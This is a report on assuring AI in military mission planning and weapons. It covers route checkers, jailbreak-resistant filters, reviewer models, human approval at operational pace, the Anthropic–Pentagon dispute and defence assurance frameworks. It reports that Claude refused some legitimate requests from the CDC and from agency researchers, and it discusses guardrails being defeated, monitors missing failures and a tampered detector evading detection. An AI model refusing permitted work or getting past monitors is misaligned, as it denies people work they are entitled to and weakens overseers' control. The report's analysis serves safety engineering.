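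Suppose a leg runs from (0, 0) to (100, 0), in kilometres, and a zone of radius 10 km is centred on (50, 5). Both waypoints are about 50 km from the centre, so a checker that tested only the waypoints would accept the leg. The formula gives t = 0.5 and a closest distance of 5 km, so the leg passes through the zone.

Engineers can verify a checker this short to a high assurance level, so the language model needs no assurance against this hazard, as in Sha's Simplex architecture. The arrangement also has an easy safe state. If the checker rejects a plan, the aircraft stays on the ground while the model tries again or an officer draws the route by hand.

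The officer must also see the same plan that the code checked. If the model writes both the record and a summary, the summary may describe a bridge while the record contains the coordinates of a clinic. Developers can prevent this by using ordinary code to produce the map and summary from the record.

Even a perfect checker only compares the plan with data that somebody supplied. The table applies this to a strike mission, using illustrative limits.

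| Part of the plan | What code can check | What the check assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Every leg avoids the listed zones | The list is complete and current |
| Fuel | The aircraft lands with at least 600 kg | The wind forecast and fuel-burn figures are right |
| Target position | It is at least 500 m from every site on the no-strike list | Every protected site is on the list |
| Time of attack | It falls within the hours the commander allowed | No civilians will be there |
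| Reason for attack | The plan cites a report less than 24 hours old | The report is true |

The case in the third row resembles a real disaster. On 28 February an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a military base, and according to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that US intelligence maps did not show its conversion to civilian use. It is unclear whether AI played any role, and officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error. But the target would have passed a no-strike check based on those maps, whether a person or an AI had proposed it.

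### Learned filters

Some dangers cannot be expressed as fields in a record. For example, an officer might ask the planner how to make a strike look like an accident, and no simple rule covers every way of phrasing this request. Developers therefore train classifiers on examples of harmful and harmless text to screen requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user.

Published results show that such filters can be useful. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters meant to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. They used 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to get around Claude's safety training. The filters cut the prompts' success rate from 86% to 4.4% and raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer version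 refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

These are a supplier's measurements of its own product, and they do not amount to a guarantee. People have repeatedly defeated learned guardrails. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran in February 2025, four participants got past the filters on all eight test questions. A low success rate per attempt is also less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded would be

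1 − 0.956¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower. A correct route checker, by contrast, rejects a forbidden route every time it is submitted.

The false-refusal rates may not carry over to military work either. A staff that makes 2,000 requests a day would get about eight extra refusals at the 2025 rate and one at the 2026 rate. But mission planners routinely write about missiles and attacks, and a filter trained on civilian traffic would probably block far more of their requests. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude similarly refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, according to the district court. Anthropic then worked with the agency to adapt the model to its needs.

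These filters also do not address the planner's most likely failure, a plausible false statement. A wrong grid reference looks much like a right one, so a classifier that screens for harmful content is unlikely to block it.

### A second model as reviewer

A second language model can check a plan for mistakes that fixed rules and content filters would miss. It might flag a route that passes over a town on market day, or a stated purpose that does not match the chosen weapon. Developers cannot prove that it will catch a given mistake. They can only insert known errors into plans and count how many it finds.

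Such a count can overstate how much the reviewer helps. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous mistake in 2% of its plans, and the reviewer finds 70% of the errors that testers inserted. If it did equally well on the planner's own mistakes, 0.6% of plans would still contain one. But the two models may have learned the same false facts from similar text. If the reviewer catches only 20% of the planner's own mistakes, 1.6% of plans would still contain one, and the reviewer would have added little. Grosvenor and colleagues note that a reviewing model often shares the first model's training lineage and blind spots, but they do not measure how often reviewers fail.

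Shared errors of this kind are plausible because language models often produce false information. War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, cites the HalluLens benchmark, on which leading models hallucinated on roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. When asked about things that do not exist, they made up answers up to 94% of the time. The short questions test recall of training data, so a planner that works from supplied documents should do better.

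Developers can simplify the reviewing model's task by requiring the planner to quote a source for every factual claim. Ordinary code can then confirm that the quoted sentence appears in the source. The reviewing model only has to judge whether the sentence supports the claim, which is easier than judging the whole plan. Neither step checks whether the sentence is true, so a claim supported by an outdated report would pass both.

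### Human approval at the pace of operations

Human approval is the last guardrail, and the only one that can draw on knowledge outside the system. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the US military says humans make the final decisions. Engineers can partly enforce this by having the software block any plan an officer hasn't approved. They can then prove that an officer approved a plan, but not that the officer examined it.

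Time limits how thorough the examination can be. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. The table assumes 20 reviewers are on duty around the clock, do nothing else, and examine each target once.

| Pace | A new target every | Time for each review |
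|---|---|---|
| 13,000 targets in 38 days, the average in Iran | 4.2 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 1,000 in 24 hours, the first day in Iran | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 in a day, the pace Maven's managers now claim | 17 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 1,000 decisions an hour, a stated goal | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

War on the Rocks reports the claimed pace and the hourly goal. The number of people who reviewed targets in Iran is not public, and a larger staff would have had more time for each target. A reviewer with 29 minutes could compare recent satellite images and look for a school in civilian records, while one with 72 seconds could probably do little more than read the recommendation. A commander could restore the 29 minutes at the fastest pace by assigning about 480 reviewers, but that would lose most of the saving in staff.

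Reviewers with enough time may still defer to the machine. Klare reports a warning from Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, that approval could become "a mere formality". War on the Rocks adds that models invite deference because they present articulate advice with precise coordinates. The only accuracy figures it gives for Maven are from 2024, when the system correctly identified 60% of objects and human analysts 84%. At those rates, analysts who accepted every label would have been right 24 percentage points less often than analysts who looked for themselves. The figures are for Maven's vision models, which may have improved since.

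An air force can test whether its officers properly check the plans they review. It can insert plans with known errors into the queue during an exercise, run the exercise at wartime pace, and count how many the officers reject. It can also record how long they spend on each plan and which other sources they open. The Pentagon has taken a step towards such tests. In March 2026 it asked companies for an evaluation system, called Mystic Depot, that would also test whether people and AI together do better than either alone, according to ExecutiveGov.

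### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows why the location of a guardrail matters. Anthropic's contracts barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's argument on weapons is mainly about reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive supports partially autonomous weapons such as those used in Ukraine, and says that fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defence (Amodei, 2026). But he calls today's leading models "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and says that the necessary guardrails do not exist yet. He offered to work with the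 department on reliability research, and says that the department did not accept.

The Pentagon replied that military decisions belong to the government and that no supplier should have a veto over them. It has also said it does not intend to use Claude for the two disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Its safety argument is that if a model declines a request in the middle of an operation, the people who depend on it may die.

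Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August 2026 the district court struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence before the court included an earlier case in which Claude refused to answer researchers at one agency. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Neither court ruled on whether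 Claude is reliable enough for use in a weapon.

The technical facts in the district court's order are more useful for assurance. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. It lacks the switch and backup that runtime assurance pairs with a monitor. The ban on autonomous warfare was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the department used the model. The remaining protection was the model's training, which can make it refuse some requests, though nobody can list in advance which ones.

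Anthropic fears that a model will act wrongly, while the Pentagon fears that it will refuse a request it should carry out. Trained refusals address neither concern well because they are hard to predict. A fixed rule outside the model would be easier for both sides to accept on technical grounds, since commanders could read it and test it before an operation. The two sides would still have to settle who writes the rule, though suppliers may lose that role. War on the Rocks reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that limit its use of their technology. That would leave the military to provide its own guardrails.

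### Whether foundation models belong in critical systems

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects to much more than autonomous weapons. She bases her argument on the risk thresholds that safety engineers set in advance. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), she and Sarah Myers West argue that AI developers use talk of an arms race to discard thresholds established in the nuclear age. The AI Now Institute reports Khlaaf as saying that, judging by their published evaluations, the four commercial models the Pentagon contracted for in 2025 would probably not meet the usual defence thresholds for critical systems.

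Her second argument concerns systems that chain several models together, as Maven does. Each model's errors feed into the next. If four stages are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right in only

0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of cases.

Later stages might correct some earlier errors, but they can also make others more convincing. For example, a doubtful detection looks more credible once a language model has written a paragraph explaining why it matters. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) also argue in *Mind the Gap* that commercial foundation models give an enemy new ways to attack the military systems built on them.

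Khlaaf's objection is well founded for the models themselves, since developers cannot specify or prove the behaviour of a large language model well enough for high assurance levels. But thresholds apply to hazards, and a system can meet a threshold even if one of its components cannot. The route checker, for example, protects against entry into a listed zone however poor the planner is. Her objection applies fully where no such check exists, as with the identity of a target.

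The European Defence Agency recommends a standard, system-level framework for evaluating general-purpose AI in mission planning, threat analysis and decision support. Evaluators would match their effort to the risk and include monitoring and human oversight in the assessment. They would judge accuracy, transparency, robustness, and compliance with ethical and legal requirements. For mission planning, the agency wants them to look for invented information, unexplained recommendations and leaks of sensitive data.

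Suppose evaluators use this approach to test the imaginary aircraft's planner on 1,000 past missions, and 40 of its drafts contain a dangerous error. The fixed checks reject 30 of those drafts and the officers reject 6, so 4 get through. Testing the model alone would have given an error rate of 4%, compared with 0.4% for the whole system. The evaluators could also study the four remaining errors to see whether new checks would catch them. However, the agency's recommendation lists criteria without pass marks, so a ministry could run the test and accept any result.

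### Which uses the guardrails can support

The argument for limited advisory use is that a model can do valuable work without making the final decision on safety. Grosvenor and colleagues exclude language models from consequential safety decisions but would let them help people state what they want and review evidence. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour, because it lets people validate the AI's labels quickly and easily. Since a fast review can also be shallow, the exercise with 20 staff is better evidence of speed than of rigour.

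The strength of this case depends on the hazard. On a reconnaissance flight, the main dangers in a plan are forbidden airspace, lack of fuel and impossible manoeuvres. The checks can detect all three from the record, so they protect the aircraft even if a tired officer approves the plan without reading it. On a strike against a mobile launcher, the same checks cover the route, but no field in the record can establish that the object at the target position is a launcher. Protection then depends on an officer who has time to check the target against a source that did not pass through the model. If a language model selects and attacks such targets without a person, that protection is absent, and the objections from Amodei and Khlaaf currently have no technical answer.

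Advisory use can also become riskier without any change to the software. CSIS reports that Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that before such systems his people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Suppose a team used to spend 100 minutes on each target, 97 of them collecting data, and a language model cuts the collection to 7 minutes. The team could then spend 93 minutes analysing each target, or it could process ten targets in the same 100 minutes, with three minutes of analysis for each, as before. A commander under pressure to strike quickly has a strong reason to choose the ten targets.

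## How defence frameworks combine the two kinds of evidence

A ministry deciding whether to accept the imaginary aircraft will have evidence from both development assurance and runtime assurance. Someone must judge whether that evidence is enough and take responsibility for the remaining risk. European, British and American defence bodies have published approaches to this judgement, and they differ most on who makes it.

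### Why the European Defence Agency expects the balance to shift

In its May 2025 white paper, the European Defence Agency begins its argument with the operational design domain (ODD). An airliner's ODD stays nearly constant, so evidence gathered across a civil ODD stays relevant for years. In war, an enemy can change the ODD, and the agency expects the conditions a military system meets to drift away from the ones its developers wrote down.

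Development assurance is weakened most, because each piece of its evidence applies to stated conditions. A good test result on bare launchers gives a commander little evidence of how the system will perform on launchers under branches. The agency adds that AI and autonomy in any case make it harder to check a system comprehensively before fielding, and concludes that developers will need more runtime assurance to compensate. Besides monitors and backups, it lists assertions, which are conditions the software must satisfy at set points while it runs, and watchdog timers, which detect a program that has stopped responding. A diagram in the white paper shows the balance shifting from development assurance towards runtime assurance, but it is only qualitative, and the agency did not measure how much of either kind any system needed.

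The argument is convincing about how quickly evidence gathered before fielding goes out of date, but less convincing about whether monitors will stay effective as conditions change. A ground-collision monitor probably would, because an enemy can't change how an aircraft pulls out of a dive. A monitor that compares images with the training data might not, because it relies on the same data as the detector, and new camouflage can make both obsolete at once.

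The agency also considers runtime assurance unfinished. It asks for research on drone swarms, where monitors must keep the whole group safe, and on when a system may make a decision without its operator or extend its own ODD. It also wants monitors that resist cyberattack and leave enough computing power and energy for the main function.

In one of the agency's examples, runtime evidence makes up for missing development evidence. A European ministry may hesitate to use foreign AI technology because an adversary could exploit a hidden vulnerability in it. The agency suggests that an effective, independent monitor could justify using the technology, provided that the monitor can detect any unintended behaviour. That condition is hard to meet for a target detector, because if someone had tampered with the model to mark a certain type of bus as a launcher, the result would look like any other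 confident detection.

The agency offers the white paper as "food for thought", and it is not binding. The paper is also inconsistent about deception. Its case for a changing ODD depends on tricks such as painting tanks pink, yet one passage calls these a "very remote concern" when autonomous vehicles still struggle to travel cross-country without GPS. Thales likewise presents runtime assurance and faster requalification as new paradigms, but its support is not independent because Fateh Kaakai and Michel Barreteau co-wrote both papers.

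### Retraining a detector overnight

In the agency's main example, missile batteries are camouflaged overnight and a fighter aircraft's detector then misses them. The agency wants the air force to retrain the model and approve it before the next day's mission, which leaves no time to repeat the whole W-shaped lifecycle. It calls this approach incremental qualification. The approval authorities would help formalise how to balance the safety of the system and its users against the aims of the war. Developers would test each update in controlled conditions, then introduce it gradually into live missions and use the results to improve later versions. The agency does not specify what the air force would have to show at each stage.

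The retrained detector would first have to find the camouflaged batteries. Suppose reconnaissance has confirmed 12, and the developers use pictures of eight for training and keep the other four for testing. If the detector finds all four, testers can be 95% confident only that it misses no more than 53% of batteries, because a detector with that miss rate would still find all four about one time in 20. More photographs of the same four batteries would add little, and synthetic pictures would add only the kinds of camouflage the developers imagine.

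The air force would also have to check for new false targets, because a detector that has learned to recognise a launcher under branches may start to mark buses parked under trees. Evidence about these errors is easier to get, since buses and trees are common and the air force can photograph them long before a war. If the new model marks none of 3,000 different civilian vehicles photographed under trees, the air force can rule out an error rate above about 0.1%. By morning, it could therefore have much better evidence about the danger to civilians than about the danger to its own pilots.

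Retraining can make a network lose abilities it had learned earlier, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Testing the retrained network on a stored set of 100,000 images would reveal much of this loss, and would take the aircraft's computer about half an hour at 50 images a second. Any monitor that tracks the network's internal values would also need recalibrating, because retraining changes those values.

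A result based on four batteries is strong enough to justify only some uses of the model. If pilots use it only to steer around possible batteries, a false detection wastes some fuel. A missed battery leaves them no worse off than they would be with the old model, as long as they do not assume that an empty display means a clear route. The air force could therefore fly the new model the next day as a warning aid, with weapon release locked for anything that only the new model has found. The lock is a form of runtime assurance that lets the air force field the model early with less development evidence.

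### The British directive and the Dstl guide

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) is compulsory for the ministry's staff. It separates what teams "must" do from what they "should" do. Its cover note describes it as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

Before fielding, teams must analyse the hazards that the AI introduces and pass any new ones to the engineers responsible for the whole system's safety. The directive treats it as impossible to trace a requirement into a network's weights, so teams must instead show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the requirement's intent. They must test the AI across its operational design domain, including the boundaries and realistic edge cases, and demonstrate that it behaves safely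 when an input falls outside it.

They must also limit the system's behaviour, for example in space, time or function, so they can quantify the risks better. This rule makes runtime limits part of the evidence before fielding. If the imaginary aircraft can release weapons only inside a surveyed two-kilometre square, planners can count the civilian vehicles that use the roads there instead of estimating the traffic across a whole province.

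Once the system is in use, staff must monitor both its surroundings and its performance. After each update they must test the old behaviour as well as the new, and they must withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The monitoring requirement is weak because it specifies only an "appropriate" rate. A monthly check may suit a logistics tool, but it would miss the camouflaged batteries for weeks. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that contracts do not yet include the monitoring duty. Without such terms, a supplier may not have to provide the logs, and the ministry could end up like the American projects whose officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems.

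The directive is more specific about who accepts the risk. Each major organisation within the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When a system passes from developers to users, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. Teams also give each use of AI an ethical risk rating, which determines who has to approve it.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
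|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, a top civil servant, or by exception ministers |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the investment approvals committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which may delegate the decision |

The rating refers to residual risk, which the UK Ministry of Defence defines as the risk left when the controls are in place and "working as intended". A monitor could therefore lower the risk rating for a detector's errors from severe to moderate, which would move the decision from the top of the ministry to a single service. If the team has overestimated the monitor, it has also sent the decision to someone too junior. The ministry does not make its detailed rating method generally available, so outsiders cannot check the thresholds between ratings.

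JSP 936 also allows a comparison with whatever the AI replaces. Suppose staff officers make a dangerous mistake in one route plan out of 500. A team could argue that the language model is acceptable if it does no worse. This is more realistic than demanding perfection, but somebody has to measure the officers' error rate first, and the model could match that rate while making mistakes that reviewers do not expect. Where the limits of the assurance itself leave too much risk, the directive forbids the use of AI.

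Dstl's older guide is advisory and leaves the decision makers who read it to decide whether to accept risk. It divides evidence into process-based evidence, about how developers worked, and product-based evidence, from tests of the finished item and experience in service. An assurance case generally contains both. Dstl also tells testers to try to make the system misbehave, because a team that finds no negative evidence has probably not looked hard enough. Any change to the data, the algorithm or the hardware requires retesting, both before and after fielding.

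The guide also ties the amount of assurance to exposure, meaning how many systems operate and for how long, so evidence that is good enough for a short trial may not be good enough for a fleet. Suppose the imaginary aircraft has an average of one dangerous failure per 100,000 flight hours. In a trial of four aircraft flying 50 hours each, the chance of a failure would be about 0.2%. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 300 hours a year, would have about three failures in ten years.

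The Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for practitioners. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it indicates how the ministry expects suppliers to design their AI, provide evidence for it and assure it in practice.

### The American claims-based framework

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work in the Pentagon's digital and AI office, propose organising assurance around claims. Their framework is not department policy. The top-level claim is that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. The development team breaks this into smaller claims and decides in advance what evidence each one needs and who will review it.

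The team then assesses the system, fixes any problems and checks the fixes, repeating these steps until the relevant stakeholders accept the top-level claim. Their acceptance holds only while the system stays within its scope, remains effective and poses acceptable risks, so the team must keep monitoring it, handle incidents, and reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes. Retraining counts as a modification that needs its own review procedure.

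The framework's main advantage is that it combines reviews that different offices usually carry out separately. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot that passes a cybersecurity test and a safety review. The cybersecurity team looks for familiar software vulnerabilities but does not test the robot with altered images. The safety board checks the mechanical parts but does not consider that an altered image could cause a dangerous manoeuvre. Each review is correct within its scope, but neither covers this attack. If the reviews were combined into a single set of claims, someone would have to state that altered images cannot cause an unsafe manoeuvre, and the missing evidence would be obvious.

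The framework's main weakness is that it sets no acceptable level of risk or performance and assigns no roles. Each programme defines how its stakeholders express their confidence. A programme could fill the gap with the severity categories and risk levels of MIL-STD-882E, which the framework draws on. But a programme under pressure to field a system quickly could choose lenient criteria and still complete every step.

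| | Before fielding | In use | Who accepts the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Defence Agency | The W-shaped lifecycle, with shorter staged qualification for updates | More monitoring and recovery, with feedback from missions | Approval authorities, under a trade-off they have yet to formalise |
| UK Ministry of Defence | Tests across the ODD, safe behaviour outside it, and limits on what the system can do | Monitoring of surroundings and performance, with tests after each update | The receiving organisation's senior AI officer, with higher approval for higher residual risk |
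| Dstl | Evidence about both process and product, including attempts to make the system fail | Runtime assurance where the system may meet the unexpected | The decision makers whom the guide advises |
| Kapusta and colleagues | Acceptance of the top-level claim, on evidence the team specified in advance | Monitoring, incident handling and regular reassessment | Stakeholders whom each programme chooses |

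### How architecture can lower an assurance level

None of these approaches specifies how much of one kind of evidence can replace the other. In civil aviation, ARP4754B, SAE International's guideline for developing aircraft systems, provides a partial rule. A function that could cause a catastrophic failure by itself needs assurance level A. If the catastrophe requires two independent functions to go wrong together, developers can either develop one to level A and the other to at least level C, or develop both to level B. Each function must still meet the level required for the effect of its own failure.

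For the collision-avoidance network, the first option means a level A monitor and backup around a level C network. The draft standard for learned components covers nothing above level C, so it would cover the network in this arrangement but not on its own. The second option is unavailable because the draft standard does not cover level B.

Because the minimum is level C, developers would have to assure the network even if the monitor were perfect. ASTM's practice for runtime assurance allows main functions with no evidence of such assurance. MIL-STD-882E is stricter, since a network with a single independent monitor stays at the most demanding software index. The same design can therefore greatly reduce development work under one set of rules but not under another.

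ARP4754B allows a lower development assurance level for independent functions, but developers cannot justify it by calculating a low probability of failure. They have to show that the two functions do not share requirements that could contain the same mistake, and that the teams did not build the same design error into both. Either would be hard to show for two networks trained on the same images.

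### What a shared cause does to the numbers

Butler and Finelli's warning about multiplying failure rates also applies to a network and its monitor. Suppose the collision-avoidance network gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 flight hours, and its monitor misses one dangerous command in 1,000. If the misses are unrelated to whatever made the network fail, the rate of dangerous commands that get through is

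10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour,

which is the civil limit for a hazardous failure. Now suppose that some causes, such as a wrong position from the navigation system, both mislead the network and blind the monitor. Let λ be the network's failure rate, β the share of its failures that also blind the monitor, and m the share of the remaining failures that the monitor misses. The rate becomes

λ × [β + (1 − β)m].

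If β is 10%, this gives

10⁻⁴ × [0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001] ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour,

about a hundred times worse than the first result.

| Share of network failures that also blind the monitor | Dangerous commands that get through, per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

If 10% of the network's failures are shared with the monitor, improving the monitor hardly helps. Even if it missed only one in a million of the other failures, the total would fall by less than 1%. Making the network fail a tenth as often would cut the total to a tenth. Separating the sensors well enough to reduce the shared failures from 10% to 1% would have roughly the same effect.

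Developers therefore need evidence that the monitor is independent of the network, as well as evidence about each. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of the network's failures, testers need about 300 failures, and the monitor must catch them all. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that would take three million flight hours, or 100 years for 100 aircraft each flying 300 hours a year, so testers have to provoke failures and argue that these resemble natural ones. Inserting random errors into the network's commands would be misleading, because a monitor with correct sensor readings could catch almost all of them and still miss every failure that starts with a navigation fault. Inspecting the design for shared sensors, power supplies and data gives results that take longer to quantify, but it can find such a fault before any flight.

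The required quality of the monitor also depends on how often the network fails, which engineers estimate from development and testing evidence. If the two share no causes of failure, the monitor can miss one failure in 10 and still keep the system at 10⁻⁷ per hour when the network fails once in a million hours, but it can miss only one in 100,000 when the network fails once in 100 hours. In Zheng and colleagues' design, testing similarly supplies the failure modes and alarm thresholds that the runtime layer uses.

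A monitor with a mathematical proof needs less of this evidence, because it misses a dangerous command only when one of the proof's assumptions fails. Monitors for camera images have no such proof, and a monitor with the 48% detection rate from the runway experiment would cut the failure rate by less than half.

Overnight retraining can change both how often a network fails and what share of those failures its monitor misses. If the new version fails once in 100 hours instead of once in 10,000, an unchanged monitor that misses one failure in 1,000 will let through a hundred times as many. New camouflage may also increase the share of network failures that the monitor misses. A ministry that relies more on runtime assurance because its models change quickly therefore still needs some fresh evidence about each new version.

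### Writing the argument down

An assurance case brings these figures together and shows what each one depends on. Part of the case for the collision-avoidance network might look like this, with a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The network gives a dangerous command at most once in 10,000 hours within its ODD | Proofs, tests and data records, organised with a method such as AMLAS | Aircraft that fly faster than those in the training table |
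| Apart from shared causes, the monitor misses at most one of these commands in 1,000 | Proof of its code, and failures that testers provoke | Sensor readings that arrive later than the tests assumed |
| At most one network failure in 1,000 also blinds the monitor | Separate sensors and power supplies, and a search for shared data | A navigation fault that reaches both |
| The backup can recover from every state in which it takes over | Simulations and flight tests | A heavier weapon load |
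| The aircraft stops relying on the network outside the ODD | Checks of height, speed and position in flight | A condition that no sensor measures |
| Staff record failures and correct the figures above | Flight logs and a named person who reviews them | Missing logs |

The first two rows multiply to 10⁻⁷, so the design appears to meet its target. The third row adds almost another 10⁻⁷, which brings the total to about twice the target, so the case fails even though every claim in it seems strict. A reviewer who received the development evidence and the monitor's test results in separate reports could easily miss this.

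Staff can also use the table to see what to recheck after a change. If the air force fits heavier weapons, it must recheck the backup and perhaps the monitor's predictions, but it can keep the proofs about the network. If it retrains the network, it must recheck all of the first three rows.

An assurance case can be well organised and still wrong, and reviewers may disagree about whether it is good enough. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports discussions with people involved in certifying machinery and AI, identifies a lack of objective criteria as a central problem. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict on the same case, but they work from different guidelines and need expertise in both safety engineering and data science. Zheng and colleagues likewise list combining different kinds of evidence as an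 open research challenge. A proof covers every input in a region, a test samples some of them, and an engineer's judgement about shared causes may not be quantified. The 0.1% in the third row could be the least certain figure in the table, and it affects the result as much as the other two.

Commercial secrecy makes that figure harder to check. The 2022 paper proposes that the supplier, manufacturer and operator build one case together, and considers letting a supplier hide the details of its part of the case to protect its intellectual property. Suppose one company supplies the aircraft's target detector, another supplies the monitor, and each hides its training data. Each part of the case could be sound, but the air force could not find out whether both companies had trained on the same images.
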